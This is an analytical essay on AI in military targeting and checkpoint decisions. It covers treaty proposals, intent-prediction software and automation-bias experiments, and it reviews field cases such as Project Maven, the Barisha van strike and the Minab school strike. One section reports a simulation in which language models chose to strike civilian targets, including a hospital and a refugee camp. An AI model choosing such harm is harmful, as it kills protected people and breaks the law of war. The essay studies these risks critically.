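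This does not make software worse on average. If the chance that the program has the flaw is also 1 in 200, the expected number of false alarms is 10 a day in both cases. But software would most likely raise no false alarms of this kind, with a small chance of a disaster. An army could reduce that risk by trying the program at a few posts first.

Such a trial may not show how the program will behave elsewhere. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues warn that AI often performs much worse in conditions unlike its training data, even when a person would consider the difference irrelevant. One of their examples is a program trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. They add that such failures can be hard to detect because nobody fully understands how the models reach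 their results.

Soldiers share mistakes too, since they get the same training and hear the same rumours. Lewis reported that US forces in Iraq changed their checkpoint methods in 2005 but failed to carry the changes over to Afghanistan, where troops faced the same problem. Engineers could send a software correction to every checkpoint within days. But somebody has to discover the error first, and false alarms are easy to overlook. Attackers would also look for flaws, and a trick that got a bomber past one checkpoint would probably work at all of them.

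### Speed and the time to resolve doubt

Arkin counted speed as an advantage because a robot could process more information before it fired. Critics worry that a faster machine will shoot before anyone has time to discover a mistake.

In April 2003, a US Patriot air-defence system in Iraq misclassified a Navy jet as a ballistic missile. The operator put the launchers into operating mode without examining the track, and the system fired automatically a few seconds later, killing the pilot. An American early-warning aircraft had already reported the jet as friendly, information that could have saved him. Patriot crews have to act quickly because a real missile would give them almost no time.

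That excuse does not apply to a robot guarding only itself, and its designers could make it wait. Fast calculation would then help the robot notice a car and signal to the driver sooner, but it would not make the driver respond any faster.

Two fast autonomous systems on opposing sides could also start a firefight by mistake. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe an autonomous system on a tense border that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. If the other side had a similar system, the exchange could start before either commander knew what the first shots meant.

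### The Red Cross position on weapons that target people

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons aimed at people. In August 2026, it proposed wording for the UN talks on autonomous weapons in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The ban would cover any such weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and any whose target profile, the general description of what triggers it, represents a person.

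The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering fighters. It also fears that police forces, criminals and terrorists would acquire them. It complained that the draft text did not ban the weapons, but still considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

A second proposal would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and missiles. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to carry troops and then returns. A weapon with an outdated target description might destroy the bus when it was full of ordinary passengers. At a checkpoint, a designer might claim that a gun was aimed at cars rather than people, but the gun would still be illegal under this rule because a family car is not military by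 nature.

The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that whoever activates such a weapon must first make sure that every strike it could make would be lawful. At a checkpoint, an officer would have to vouch for the software's judgement of every car before the shift began, which seems unworkable on a public road.

States have not accepted the ban. On 25 August 2026, the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, warned that the world was close to "crossing a moral red line" (Al-Monitor, 2026). Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) also called for decisive action before a conference in Geneva that November. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the 128 states in the relevant UN convention failed to agree on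 a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Days later, Spoljaric told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control. On 3 December, the ICRC blog post *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) again called for a specific ban on weapons that target people.

### Firing, advising fire and advising restraint

The ICRC's position paper does not cover software that only advises people. Such software could advise a gunner when to fire, or only when to hold fire. The risks of these uses differ from those of a machine that fires by itself.

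| Use | If the software mistakes a harmless driver for an attacker | If it mistakes an attacker for a harmless driver |
|---|---|---|
| Fires by itself | It kills the driver unless someone intervenes | The attacker gets through unless a soldier fires |
| Advises firing | The gunner becomes more likely to shoot | The gunner may relax because he hears no alert |
| Advises only holding fire | The gunner gets no advice | The gunner may spare the attacker |

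Supporters of advisory software often point out that a person still decides. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which works to reduce civilian casualties, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI could help militaries improve their record, but that "humans should remain accountable". Yet advice to fire can change what the gunner thinks he sees. In Taylor's experiment, a dispatcher's false report of a gun made police officers much more likely to shoot a man holding a phone. Most computer alerts would be false because attackers are so rare, and a false alert might have a similar effect, especially if the gunner trusts the computer more than he trusts a dispatcher.

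Software that can only advise holding fire avoids this, because it never labels anyone a threat. It also avoids most of the dignity objection, because a person decides on every shot. If the software fails to recognise a harmless driver, the gunner relies on his own judgement, as he does now.

The gunner may, however, treat a lack of advice from the software as permission to shoot. On the invented street described earlier, the flagged vehicles included 9,999 harmless drivers and 99 attackers. Suppose the software advised holding fire for 80 per cent of the harmless drivers and, by mistake, for 5 per cent of the attackers. It would give no advice about the remaining 2,000 or so harmless drivers and 94 attackers. About 4.5 per cent of these drivers would be attackers, compared with 1 per cent of all flagged drivers, so a gunner who took the lack of advice as confirmation of an attack would still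 nearly always be wrong.

This restraint would endanger soldiers, because the software mistook five attackers for harmless drivers. Bombers would also try to trigger the software's advice to hold back, perhaps by painting a red crescent on a van. Lewis and Ilachinski recognised that danger, and proposed that software should report protective symbols to the operator without treating them as proof that a target was protected.

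## Tests of AI on threat and intent, alone and advising people

Before software can advise a gunner to fire or to hold fire, it has to turn a camera picture into a judgement about a driver. That involves four tasks, and people often treat a good score on one as evidence about the others:

- Detection is noticing that something is there, such as a moving object on the road.
- Classification is deciding what it is, such as a van or a tank.
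- Movement prediction is estimating where it will be in a few seconds.
- Inferring intent is working out what the driver is trying to do.

HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by a German sensor maker and a research institute, illustrates the difference between detecting people and recognizing what they are doing. In one of its imagined scenarios, software guarding a military camp detects with high confidence that a group of people is approaching, but can't distinguish whether they are playing, running or possibly digging. An officer points a close-up camera at them and sees children playing, so a better view resolves the uncertainty without requiring better inference.

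### Detection, classification and movement

Detection is probably the easiest of the four. According to a white paper by HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB, software can reliably locate moving objects in aerial video that covers several square kilometres, but the objects are so small that it can identify them only roughly. The paper gives no test scores, and HENSOLDT has a commercial interest in the technology. In July 2022 the US Army Research Laboratory tested systems from three companies on detecting and responding to unknown people near a site of interest. The laboratory concluded that the systems could handle limited surveillance and reconnaissance tasks. Products have improved since, but the test was close to the job of guarding a post.

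Classification gets harder when an object is unlike anything in the training data. For the white paper, researchers trained a ship classifier on the 20 most common classes in a naval database and showed it a photograph of a whaling boat. The classifier's top result was a training ship, at 28 per cent, followed by a military patrol boat, at 20 per cent. A heat map showed that the harpoon on the bow had pushed the classifier towards "military". One photograph is too few for a proper test, but the mistake resembles that of a soldier who sees a jerry can and thinks it is a bomb.

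Software can calculate from a car's speed how much road it needs to stop, but to predict whether it will stop, the software also has to estimate what the driver has noticed and what he wants. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB suggest a system that learns the normal pattern of movement around a camp and alerts an officer to departures from it. Such a system would also flag harmless departures, such as a man driving his wife to the maternity hospital.

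### A 93 per cent score for intent

Some software already scores well at predicting intent. In *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction*, Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj (2026) reported 93 per cent accuracy for a program designed to warn a combat pilot about another aircraft. The engineers, from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, had no public data, so they simulated 500 flights for each of eight types of target, from airliners to missiles.

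Each flight lasts 20 seconds, and the program makes a new judgement every second. Nine of the 13 measurements it uses describe the target: its velocity and acceleration in three directions, its altitude, how fast it is turning and how strongly it reflects radar. The other four are the distance between the two aircraft and three angles that show where each is pointing and which is behind the other.

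Three standard classifiers first estimate the type of target. On their own they were right 74 to 81 per cent of the time. The program combines them with Dempster–Shafer theory, a way of handling evidence that allows belief in a group of answers as well as in a single one. It works in three steps:

1. It discounts each classifier by its error rate. If a classifier with 81 per cent accuracy gives a 60 per cent chance of a bomber and 30 per cent of an airliner, these become 49 and 24 per cent. A further 19 per cent goes to "could be anything".
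2. It moves some belief to a joint answer for types that look alike. In this example, "bomber or airliner" gets 49 per cent, which leaves 16 for "bomber" and 8 for "airliner".
3. It multiplies together the beliefs that agree, across the three classifiers and then across successive seconds. Where one classifier points to a bomber and another to an airliner, the conflict adds to the joint answer.

Accuracy for type was 88 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the standard way of combining the same evidence. Answering "bomber or airliner" is sensible caution for a pilot, but it also makes a high score easier to achieve, because that answer counts as correct for either. A single classifier must rate a bomber more than about 3.6 times as likely as an airliner before "bomber" alone becomes its strongest answer. The simulation may also have made bombers and airliners harder to tell apart than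 they really are, because both fly at 75 to 105 metres a second in it, less than half the cruising speed of real airliners.

To judge intent, the program combines the type with the target's behaviour. A target is "attacking" if it is getting closer, pointing at the pilot's aircraft and, when behind it, flying in broadly the same direction. The engineers then defined intent as follows:

| Type of target | Attacking | Not attacking |
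|---|---|---|
| Bomber, fighter or missile | Hostile | Suspicious |
| Military helicopter, small drone or uncertain type | Hostile or suspicious | Non-hostile |
| Civilian aircraft | Suspicious | Non-hostile |

(An attacking military helicopter meets the written definitions of both "hostile" and "suspicious".)

So the engineers calculated the right answers from type and behaviour, then gave the program the same three tests of behaviour and its own estimate of the type. The 93 per cent score measures how well the program recovered their rule. That score can be higher than the score for type because confusing a bomber with a fighter doesn't change the answer about intent. Combining the evidence over time didn't make the program more accurate on intent, since a simple decision tree without that step also reached 93 per cent, though with less confidence in its answers.

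The program's ratings take no account of what the other aircraft's pilot intends. In one of the paper's examples, it rates a fighter as suspicious, then as hostile when the fighter turns towards the pilot, and as suspicious again when it turns away. A real fighter pilot might have had the same plan throughout. The US standing rules warn that an approaching aircraft may be lost or that its crew may be defecting, but the program would rate a defector who flew his fighter straight at the pilot as hostile, and a hijacker who did the same in an airliner as only suspicious. If the program could not tell an airliner from a bomber, its cautious joint answer would raise the threat level, so it could rate an innocent airliner on a converging course as hostile.

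The rule may still be useful in air combat. A pilot with seconds to react needs to know that a fighter is lining up behind him, whatever its crew intends, and the program makes each judgement in about a hundredth of a second. Bhutia and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't model deception. But a similar rule at a checkpoint would label every fast car that kept coming as hostile, and soldiers acting on that assumption have killed many harmless drivers.

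### Why true labels of intent hardly exist

The engineers in Madras had little choice but to invent their labels, because a person's real intent often never becomes known. If soldiers shoot a driver, nobody learns what he would have done next. If they turn him back, he goes home or tries another road, and usually nobody finds out which. Searching his car can show whether it held a bomb, but searching a man with a phone will not show whether he was reporting a convoy's position. Even a driver who passes without trouble may have been scouting the post for a later attack.

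If an army used its soldiers' decisions as labels instead, the software would learn their mistakes too. Suppose soldiers on the invented street labelled all 594 drivers who ignored one warning as hostile, though only 94 were attackers. A program that reproduced those labels perfectly would be wrong about 84 per cent of the drivers it labelled hostile. It would also learn to label the five attackers who obeyed the warning as harmless.

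False alarms are much easier to measure than misses. Hardly any drivers are attackers, so an army could run the software at a checkpoint for a month without showing soldiers the results, and treat nearly every flag as a false alarm. To measure misses on a road where 1 vehicle in 10,000 is an attacker, the army would have to search about 300,000 vehicles to find 30 attackers. Researchers can also hire actors and tell some of them to play bombers. The researchers then know who the "bombers" are, but the actors only behave the way they think a bomber would.

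### DARPA's attempt to provoke a reaction

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried a more active approach with URSA, a programme to find hostile people in cities before US troops come into contact with them (*Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy*). GCN (2018) reported that its drones and sensors would measure how people responded to "natural or created stimuli" to help deduce their intent. A human would still make the final decision. Defense Systems' *Can AI and autonomous systems detect hostile intent?* (2019) described the project as an experiment with human psychology as well as with sensors and AI.

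This automates the soldier's warning and has the same weakness, since attackers and harmless people may both run from a drone. The stronger argument for URSA is that a drone can start the test sooner. iHLS's *Tough Dilemma of Urban Warfare* describes a van approaching a checkpoint at 55 miles an hour, which leaves soldiers 15 seconds to decide whether it is full of explosives or children. They would need to see it from about 370 metres away to have that long. They would have less than six seconds if they first saw it at 140 metres, the distance at which Lozano first saw the Corolla. A drone further up the road could give the driver more time to respond, even if software couldn't interpret the response.

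Williams (2019) reported in *Can battlefield drones spot threats to troops?* that four companies had contracts for the first phase of URSA. Kitware, a subcontractor, counted three teams in that phase and wrote that only its own, led by SoarTech, went on to the second. The team planned field tests from 2020 to the spring of 2022. In April 2023 DARPA demonstrated the system to senior military police officers. Colonel Jonathan Bennett, who attended, wrote that they were "highly impressed" and were discussing whether to test it in training exercises. That appears to be the most recent public record of URSA. None of these accounts gives a rate of false alarms or misses, so readers cannot tell whether the system distinguished hostile people from frightened ones.

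### Language models that choose targets

Large language models can discuss a scene in words, which might make them better suited to judging intent than a program that measures angles. But the best-known kind of military test examines what they choose to attack. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) put three models through 90 simulated crises set in the South China Sea, eastern Europe or the Middle East. In each crisis, six copies of one model played six unnamed countries for 14 turns. Each turn, each country chose three actions from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomatic messages to air strikes.

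Fifteen of the actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian ones, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Drinkall counted any strike on a civilian target as a breach of the legal duty to distinguish civilians from military objectives. Strikes on dual-use targets can be lawful, depending on the circumstances. Drinkall estimated the expected death toll of each civilian or dual-use strike by averaging the deaths in three real attacks of that kind.

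| Model | Crises with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per crisis | Dual-use strikes per crisis | Expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike, early turns | Late turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about 2 in 3 | 3.5 | 17.4 | 25 | 37 |
| GPT-4o | about 1 in 3 | 1.5 | 16.8 | 13 | 22 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about 1 in 6 | 0.9 | 14.8 | 12 | 23 |

All three models attacked civilians in some crises, and the expected harm from their strikes rose as the crises went on. The region made little difference to how often they attacked civilians. LLaMA was clearly more likely than the other two to do so at least once, but the difference between GPT-4o and Gemini could be due to chance.

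Six countries choosing three actions each for 14 turns make 252 choices, so choosing at random would produce about 42 attacks on civilians per crisis. Even LLaMA attacked civilians less than a tenth as often. Drinkall acknowledges that the simulation may have encouraged aggression by making half of the options strikes. It also had no human players, so it doesn't show what officers would have done. All three models are now old, so their ranking is no guide to current ones.

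The target list labeled the hospital as a hospital, so the models also did not mistake anyone for an attacker. The test measured willingness to harm civilians, whereas most checkpoint deaths followed a mistaken belief about who was in the car. A model that refused every strike on a hospital could still mistake an ambulance for a car bomb.

An army testing models that interpret both pictures and text would need to measure their calibration as well as their average accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about one in ten of the cars it gives a 10 per cent chance of attacking will be attackers. A model that gave 10 per cent when the true chance was 0.1 per cent would put a lone driver over the 1 in 11 threshold for firing, and could get him killed. The army would also need to compare false alarms among different groups of harmless people, since a model could learn to overestimate the threat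 from men of military age, as some soldiers did. A silent trial on ordinary traffic could provide that comparison.

The trial would have to be repeated in each new place. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that a system trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe may do badly in the tropics, because engineers keep adjusting it to suit the place where they test it. If so, even broad training data would not protect drivers in a country where nobody had tested the system.

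### Random advice from a robot

Most armies say a person will make the final decision, so the effect of a machine's advice on that person matters as much as its accuracy. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave people worthless advice and measured how often they took it.

Participants played the operator of an armed drone. They saw eight aerial images for about two thirds of a second each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. After they answered, a robot agreed or disagreed at random. They could then change their answer before choosing to fire a missile or withdraw. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had told them it could be wrong.

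| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, mostly from a university | 423, online |
| Correct before advice | 72% | 65% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |
| Changed their decision to kill or spare when it disagreed | 62% | 67% |

People almost never changed their answers when the robot agreed with them. It agreed half the time, so its advice cut overall accuracy from about 72 to 63 per cent in the first experiment and from 65 to 53 per cent in the second, barely better than chance. People also became about 16 points more confident when the robot agreed, even though its agreement carried no information.

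The robot's appearance mattered little. A life-sized robot in the room was no more persuasive than its image on a screen, and a plain machine that displayed its answers as text still persuaded people to change theirs 65 per cent of the time. People who thought the robot was intelligent deferred to it more, which suggests they trusted its ability rather than being polite.

Participants had some reason to defer to the robot. In the second experiment, they rated it as better at the task than themselves. They also had no feedback and only 12 rounds in which to judge it. Even a robot that was right nine times in ten would have disagreed with a typical participant from the first experiment six or more times in about one of every six games, so participants could not have told from the number of disagreements that the robot was random. A gunner who gets new software will have the same difficulty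 judging it, because he rarely learns what the drivers he turned back intended.

One result supports using software that advises only restraint. People were readier to change "enemy" to "civilian" than the reverse, so the robot could dissuade them from killing more easily than it could persuade them to kill. The researchers saw this as a sign that participants took the task seriously. But nobody in the experiment was in danger, and a gunner who fears for his life might be readier to change "civilian" to "enemy".

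Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task was nothing like real military targeting and that future studies should test soldiers and police officers. They also suggest making people think before they receive advice, which reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. That may not be enough, because their participants had chosen an answer before the robot spoke, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed.

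### Cadets and automation bias

Soldiers may resist bad advice better than civilians do. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. They tested both groups for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was sometimes wrong, and participants could change their answer.

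In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9 per cent. Those shares seem to cover all rounds with AI advice, good or bad. When the researchers looked only at bad advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were about 8 and 18 per cent. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they heard that the AI had been extensively tested as when they heard that testing was still under way. This made almost no difference to the public.

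Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain the difference, though they can't prove it. Timing could also explain it, because the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI had become far more familiar. Skill could matter too. The public got only 52 per cent right in the practice rounds, where guessing would give 50, compared with 77 per cent for the cadets, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The adjusted figures allow for practice scores, but a few practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

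The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 per cent of the time, which would make distrust a bigger problem than trust. That figure is doubtful because the totals suggest that it includes rounds in which the advice matched what the person already thought. A cadet who was right, heard correct advice and kept her answer would count as having rejected it. Distrust can still be deadly. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, and the crew overrode it.

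Soldiers may also distrust machines more on some questions than on others. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, participants often doubted that a robot adviser understood right and wrong. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." No participant advised by the robot described following it blindly. But a gunner would ask software whether a car holds a bomb. That looks like a question of fact, and Holbrook's participants deferred readily on that kind of question.

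The cadets' results look much better than those of Holbrook's participants. If people were about as accurate in the easier rounds as in practice, cadets who began with the right answer abandoned it roughly 10 per cent of the time after wrong advice from the AI, and members of the public did so 35 per cent of the time. In Holbrook's task, 58 to 67 per cent deferred to the robot. Part of the reason for the difference may be that the cadets could check the advice against the aircraft's wings and tail, whereas Holbrook's participants could no longer see the symbol. Judging a driver's intent is more like Holbrook's task, because intent can't be checked by looking.

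The difference would matter on a busy road. In every million vehicles on the invented street, software correctly flags 99 attackers and wrongly flags 9,999 harmless vehicles. If gunners would otherwise have judged those 9,999 harmless but accepted 10 per cent of the false alerts, they would mistake about 1,000 harmless drivers for attackers. If they accepted 58 per cent, they would mistake about 5,800.

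Neither experiment tested whether people miss a danger because they are relying on a machine to alert them and it gives no alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more errors of trust with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. This is a concern for software that advises only holding fire. In the earlier example, it gave that advice for about 8,000 harmless drivers and five attackers, so it was right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. A gunner who had seen it be right all year would have little reason to check the next car it cleared.

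## What AI targeting has done in the field

Late on 26 October 2019, US aircraft fired on a van near the Syrian village of Barisha, killing two of the three men in it and maiming the third. A few hundred metres up the road, American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. In 2026 a book revealed that software had apparently flagged the van. Of the publicly known uses of AI targeting, this one most resembles a checkpoint shooting, because most of the others involve buildings or named people.

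### The van at Barisha

The software came from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that trains computer vision on drone footage to pick out people and vehicles. Most US surveillance that night was focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi (2026) recounts this in *Maven's dawn*, drawing on the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

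The rest comes mainly from a confidential Pentagon report of June 2020. NPR sued for a redacted copy, and NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) gives this order of events:

1. At the start of the raid, troops fired two volleys near the village as a general warning to stay indoors.
2. At 11:26 pm they saw the van approach a junction where they had fought armed men moments before. It turned onto the road to the compound, with US soldiers about 344 metres ahead.
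3. They watched it drive 165 metres along that road and did nothing to turn it back.
4. At 11:27 an aircraft fired warning shots across the road, 15 to 20 metres in front of the van. The van kept going and the aircraft hit it.
5. The men got out and ran, and US forces fired on them again.

NPR calculated that even at 15 miles an hour, the driver had only two or three seconds to react on an unlit road. A driver who needs a second and a half to react could stop from that speed in about 14 metres, just short of where the shots landed. At 30 miles an hour, he would have travelled 20 metres before touching the brake. The troops had much more time, because the van would have taken about 25 seconds to cover the 165 metres at 15 miles an hour and 12 seconds at 30. A warning at the start of that stretch would have given the driver most of that time to respond.

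The Pentagon bases its case on how the men reacted. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm from air strikes, quotes Captain Bill Urban, a spokesman for US Central Command. He said that anyone with no business there would have stopped and turned round, but that the van "accelerated" towards the helicopter. The men then ran towards the compound without raising their hands, and the troops took this as another sign of hostile intent. Urban acknowledged that the men had not fired, and the military found no evidence that they were armed.

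The survivor, Barakat Ahmad Barakat, says there was no warning he could recognise. He told NPR that he and two friends, the cousins Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, had finished work at an olive press and the cousins were driving him home by the shortest route. "We kept moving normally," he said, until something hit them. He lost his right hand and can use only two fingers of his left.

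Barakat and Urban disagree about the van's speed, as the two sides did about the speed of Calipari's car. Even if Urban is right that the van sped up, that is weak evidence of hostile intent, because warning shots can make harmless drivers speed up too. Running from a van that a helicopter has just hit is even weaker evidence, since almost anyone would run.

Other parts of the military's case also weakened over time. A defence official first said that the van had fired on the helicopters, according to initial reports, but an internal email from 2020 contradicted this. A pilot reported secondary explosions, which suggested weapons on board, but the Pentagon could not determine in its own report what had exploded. An analyst recommended a top-secret annex with any intelligence that the men were fighters, but Central Command later found no record that anyone had written it. Nobody from the Pentagon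 appears to have contacted Barakat before Central Command judged the claims of civilian deaths "not credible". According to Shabibi, the Pentagon opened a second review after NPR's investigation and never released the results.

Almost the only remaining evidence of hostile intent is that the van did not stop. The Pentagon may have unreleased intelligence, but on the public evidence the men were probably labourers on their way home.

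### What the software did and what people did

If Manson's account is right, Maven only detected a vehicle on the road, and it did so correctly. People judged the vehicle a threat, chose when to give a warning and decided to fire, so an inquiry that looked only for software errors would find none.

It is not certain that the software detected this particular van. Shabibi describes Maven as detecting "a vehicle" while Barakat was driving through the village, which implies that the vehicle was his. But Airwars also cites a local report that aircraft hit many moving cars that night. NPR's account of the Pentagon file says that troops saw the van at the junction and does not mention software.

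Even if it was the same van, it is unclear whether detection without context made the mistake more likely. Earlier detection should help a driver, because it gives soldiers more time to warn him. Without Maven, the soldiers might not have noticed the van until it was very close, and fired at once. But they might also never have noticed it, or noticed it only as it drove away.

Better detection also exposes more people to a soldier's judgement. Suppose ten harmless cars pass close to each raid, busy troops notice two of them, and they wrongly fire on one in every ten they notice. Over ten raids, they will hit about two harmless cars. If software finds nine of the ten cars on each raid and nothing else changes, they will hit about nine. The software would also find more attackers, and the share of attackers was probably far higher near al-Baghdadi's compound than on an ordinary road. Whether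 the software saves lives overall depends on that share and on how well the troops judge what it shows them.

Software that marks a vehicle on a screen does not provide the facts that would have cleared this van, such as where it had come from, who was inside and whether villagers usually drove that way at night. In the automation bias experiments, many people deferred even to random advice, so the commander may have treated the detection as a sign of danger. Nobody has published what he saw or heard. Most likely, Maven made the error possible by bringing the van to someone's attention, but the late warning did much more to cause it. The same detection could have saved lives if the troops had used the extra time to warn the driver sooner.

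### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

The van is one case, so it can't show whether Maven helps or harms civilians overall. Shabibi attempted a broader test in an article for Airwars, which The Intercept also published as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Maven reached Somalia in December 2017, at an airbase US special forces used to fight the militant group Al Shabaab. The article compares alleged US strikes in the two years before that month and the two years after. The table's counts come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the Intercept version, and the deaths per strike are calculated from those counts.

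| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The minimum number of civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, or roughly two thirds, and the rise in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19 or so.

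That second part may be partly due to chance. The rates represent about nine of 64 strikes (1 in 7) and about 31 of 153 (1 in 5). If the underlying risk had not changed, a gap at least that large would still occur about a quarter of the time.

Looser rules could explain both increases even if software played no part. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities (The Intercept, 2020), which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians. According to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*, commanders had mostly been limited to targeting Al Shabaab suspects who threatened the United States. After the change, they could kill anyone they judged to be a member, with less consultation between agencies. A wider choice of targets would produce more strikes, and a lower standard of certainty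 would produce more civilian deaths per strike. Shabibi also mentions that lower-ranking officers gained the power to approve strikes and that the military used more private contractors.

The new rules came nine months before Maven, so the "before" period covers 15 months under the old rules and nine under the new ones. A fairer comparison would be between those nine months and the nine after December 2017, when the rules were the same and only the software was new. The numbers would be small, but a large effect might still be visible.

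Maven could still have contributed. It is meant partly to find more targets and to shorten the time between finding and striking them, so one would expect more strikes if it worked. It may also have amplified the effect of the rules, since a wider definition of a target matters more when software can find more people who fit it. The available data can't separate Maven's effect from that of the rules, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi concedes that this makes firm conclusions "nigh impossible".

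The early software was also poor. Bot Mutiny relays Manson's report that the first Maven models had a detection accuracy below 30 per cent in unfamiliar terrain, and at times below 10. These figures may not apply to Somalia, since engineers had trained the first models on thousands of hours of footage from there. The figures also don't show whether the software mostly missed real objects or marked things that weren't there, and only the second error directly puts a harmless person under suspicion.

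So the article is right in its narrower claim that there is no evidence Maven made strikes in Somalia safer for civilians. The figures are too weak to support the headlines' suggestion that Maven made the strikes more dangerous. Palantir, which supplies the main Maven platform, replied that its technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but the quoted reply included no figures.

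### The school in Minab

By 2026 Maven had grown from a tool for finding objects in video into the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and helps staff choose and process targets. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that the number of users doubled from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September, a period that included the start of the war with Iran. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer credited the system with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about one every four minutes.

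On 28 February, the first day of that war, a strike hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Amnesty International puts the dead at 156, more than 120 of them children, while early reports said at least 175. Amnesty found that guided weapons had hit the school directly, along with 12 structures in an adjacent Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound.

Officials and journalists most consistently attribute the strike to an outdated record. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) relays Bloomberg's finding that US military databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility when it was in use as a school. According to a New York Times report, reprinted in the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, officers are supposed to catch such errors by checking old targeting data from the Defense Intelligence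 Agency against newer imagery from a second agency.

AI's contribution is much less clear. The same report says that investigators examined whether any AI model or data-processing program was to blame, and that Claude, Anthropic's language model, works with Maven but does not directly create targets. In March, Central Command declined to tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether AI had a role. More than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) found that there was still no final accounting. According to Egypt Independent, lawmakers say that an investigator submitted a first version of the findings in April and that Central Command has held on to it since. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, wrote in late November that the Pentagon had still not released it. He added that media reports citing US officials blamed old intelligence, ignored warnings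 and too much reliance on AI.

There is good evidence that a US weapon hit the school, that the record was out of date, and that commanders used Maven in the opening bombardment. There is no public proof that Maven proposed or ranked this target, or that anyone skipped a check because the software seemed to have done it. Outdated records can lead to deadly strikes even without AI. In 1999, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence staff put a Yugoslav arms agency at the wrong address, and the databases meant to catch such mistakes did not show the embassy at its new site.

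AI could most plausibly have made things worse by speeding up targeting. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review each target. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every minute and a half. That rate doesn't show how long anyone had to check each target, because many people work in parallel and staff can prepare a list weeks ahead. But even a low rate of bad records matters at that scale. If 1 in 1,000 of the 13,000 targets had an entry as wrong as Minab's, there would be 13 such sites.

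Central Command, the Pentagon and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven. The Yeshiva World reports that the software can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is in civilian use. These features resemble the tools Lewis and Ilachinski proposed in 2022. Maven still can't correct the official databases by itself. The changes suggest that Maven's makers thought software could have helped prevent the strike, though they don't prove that the old version caused it.

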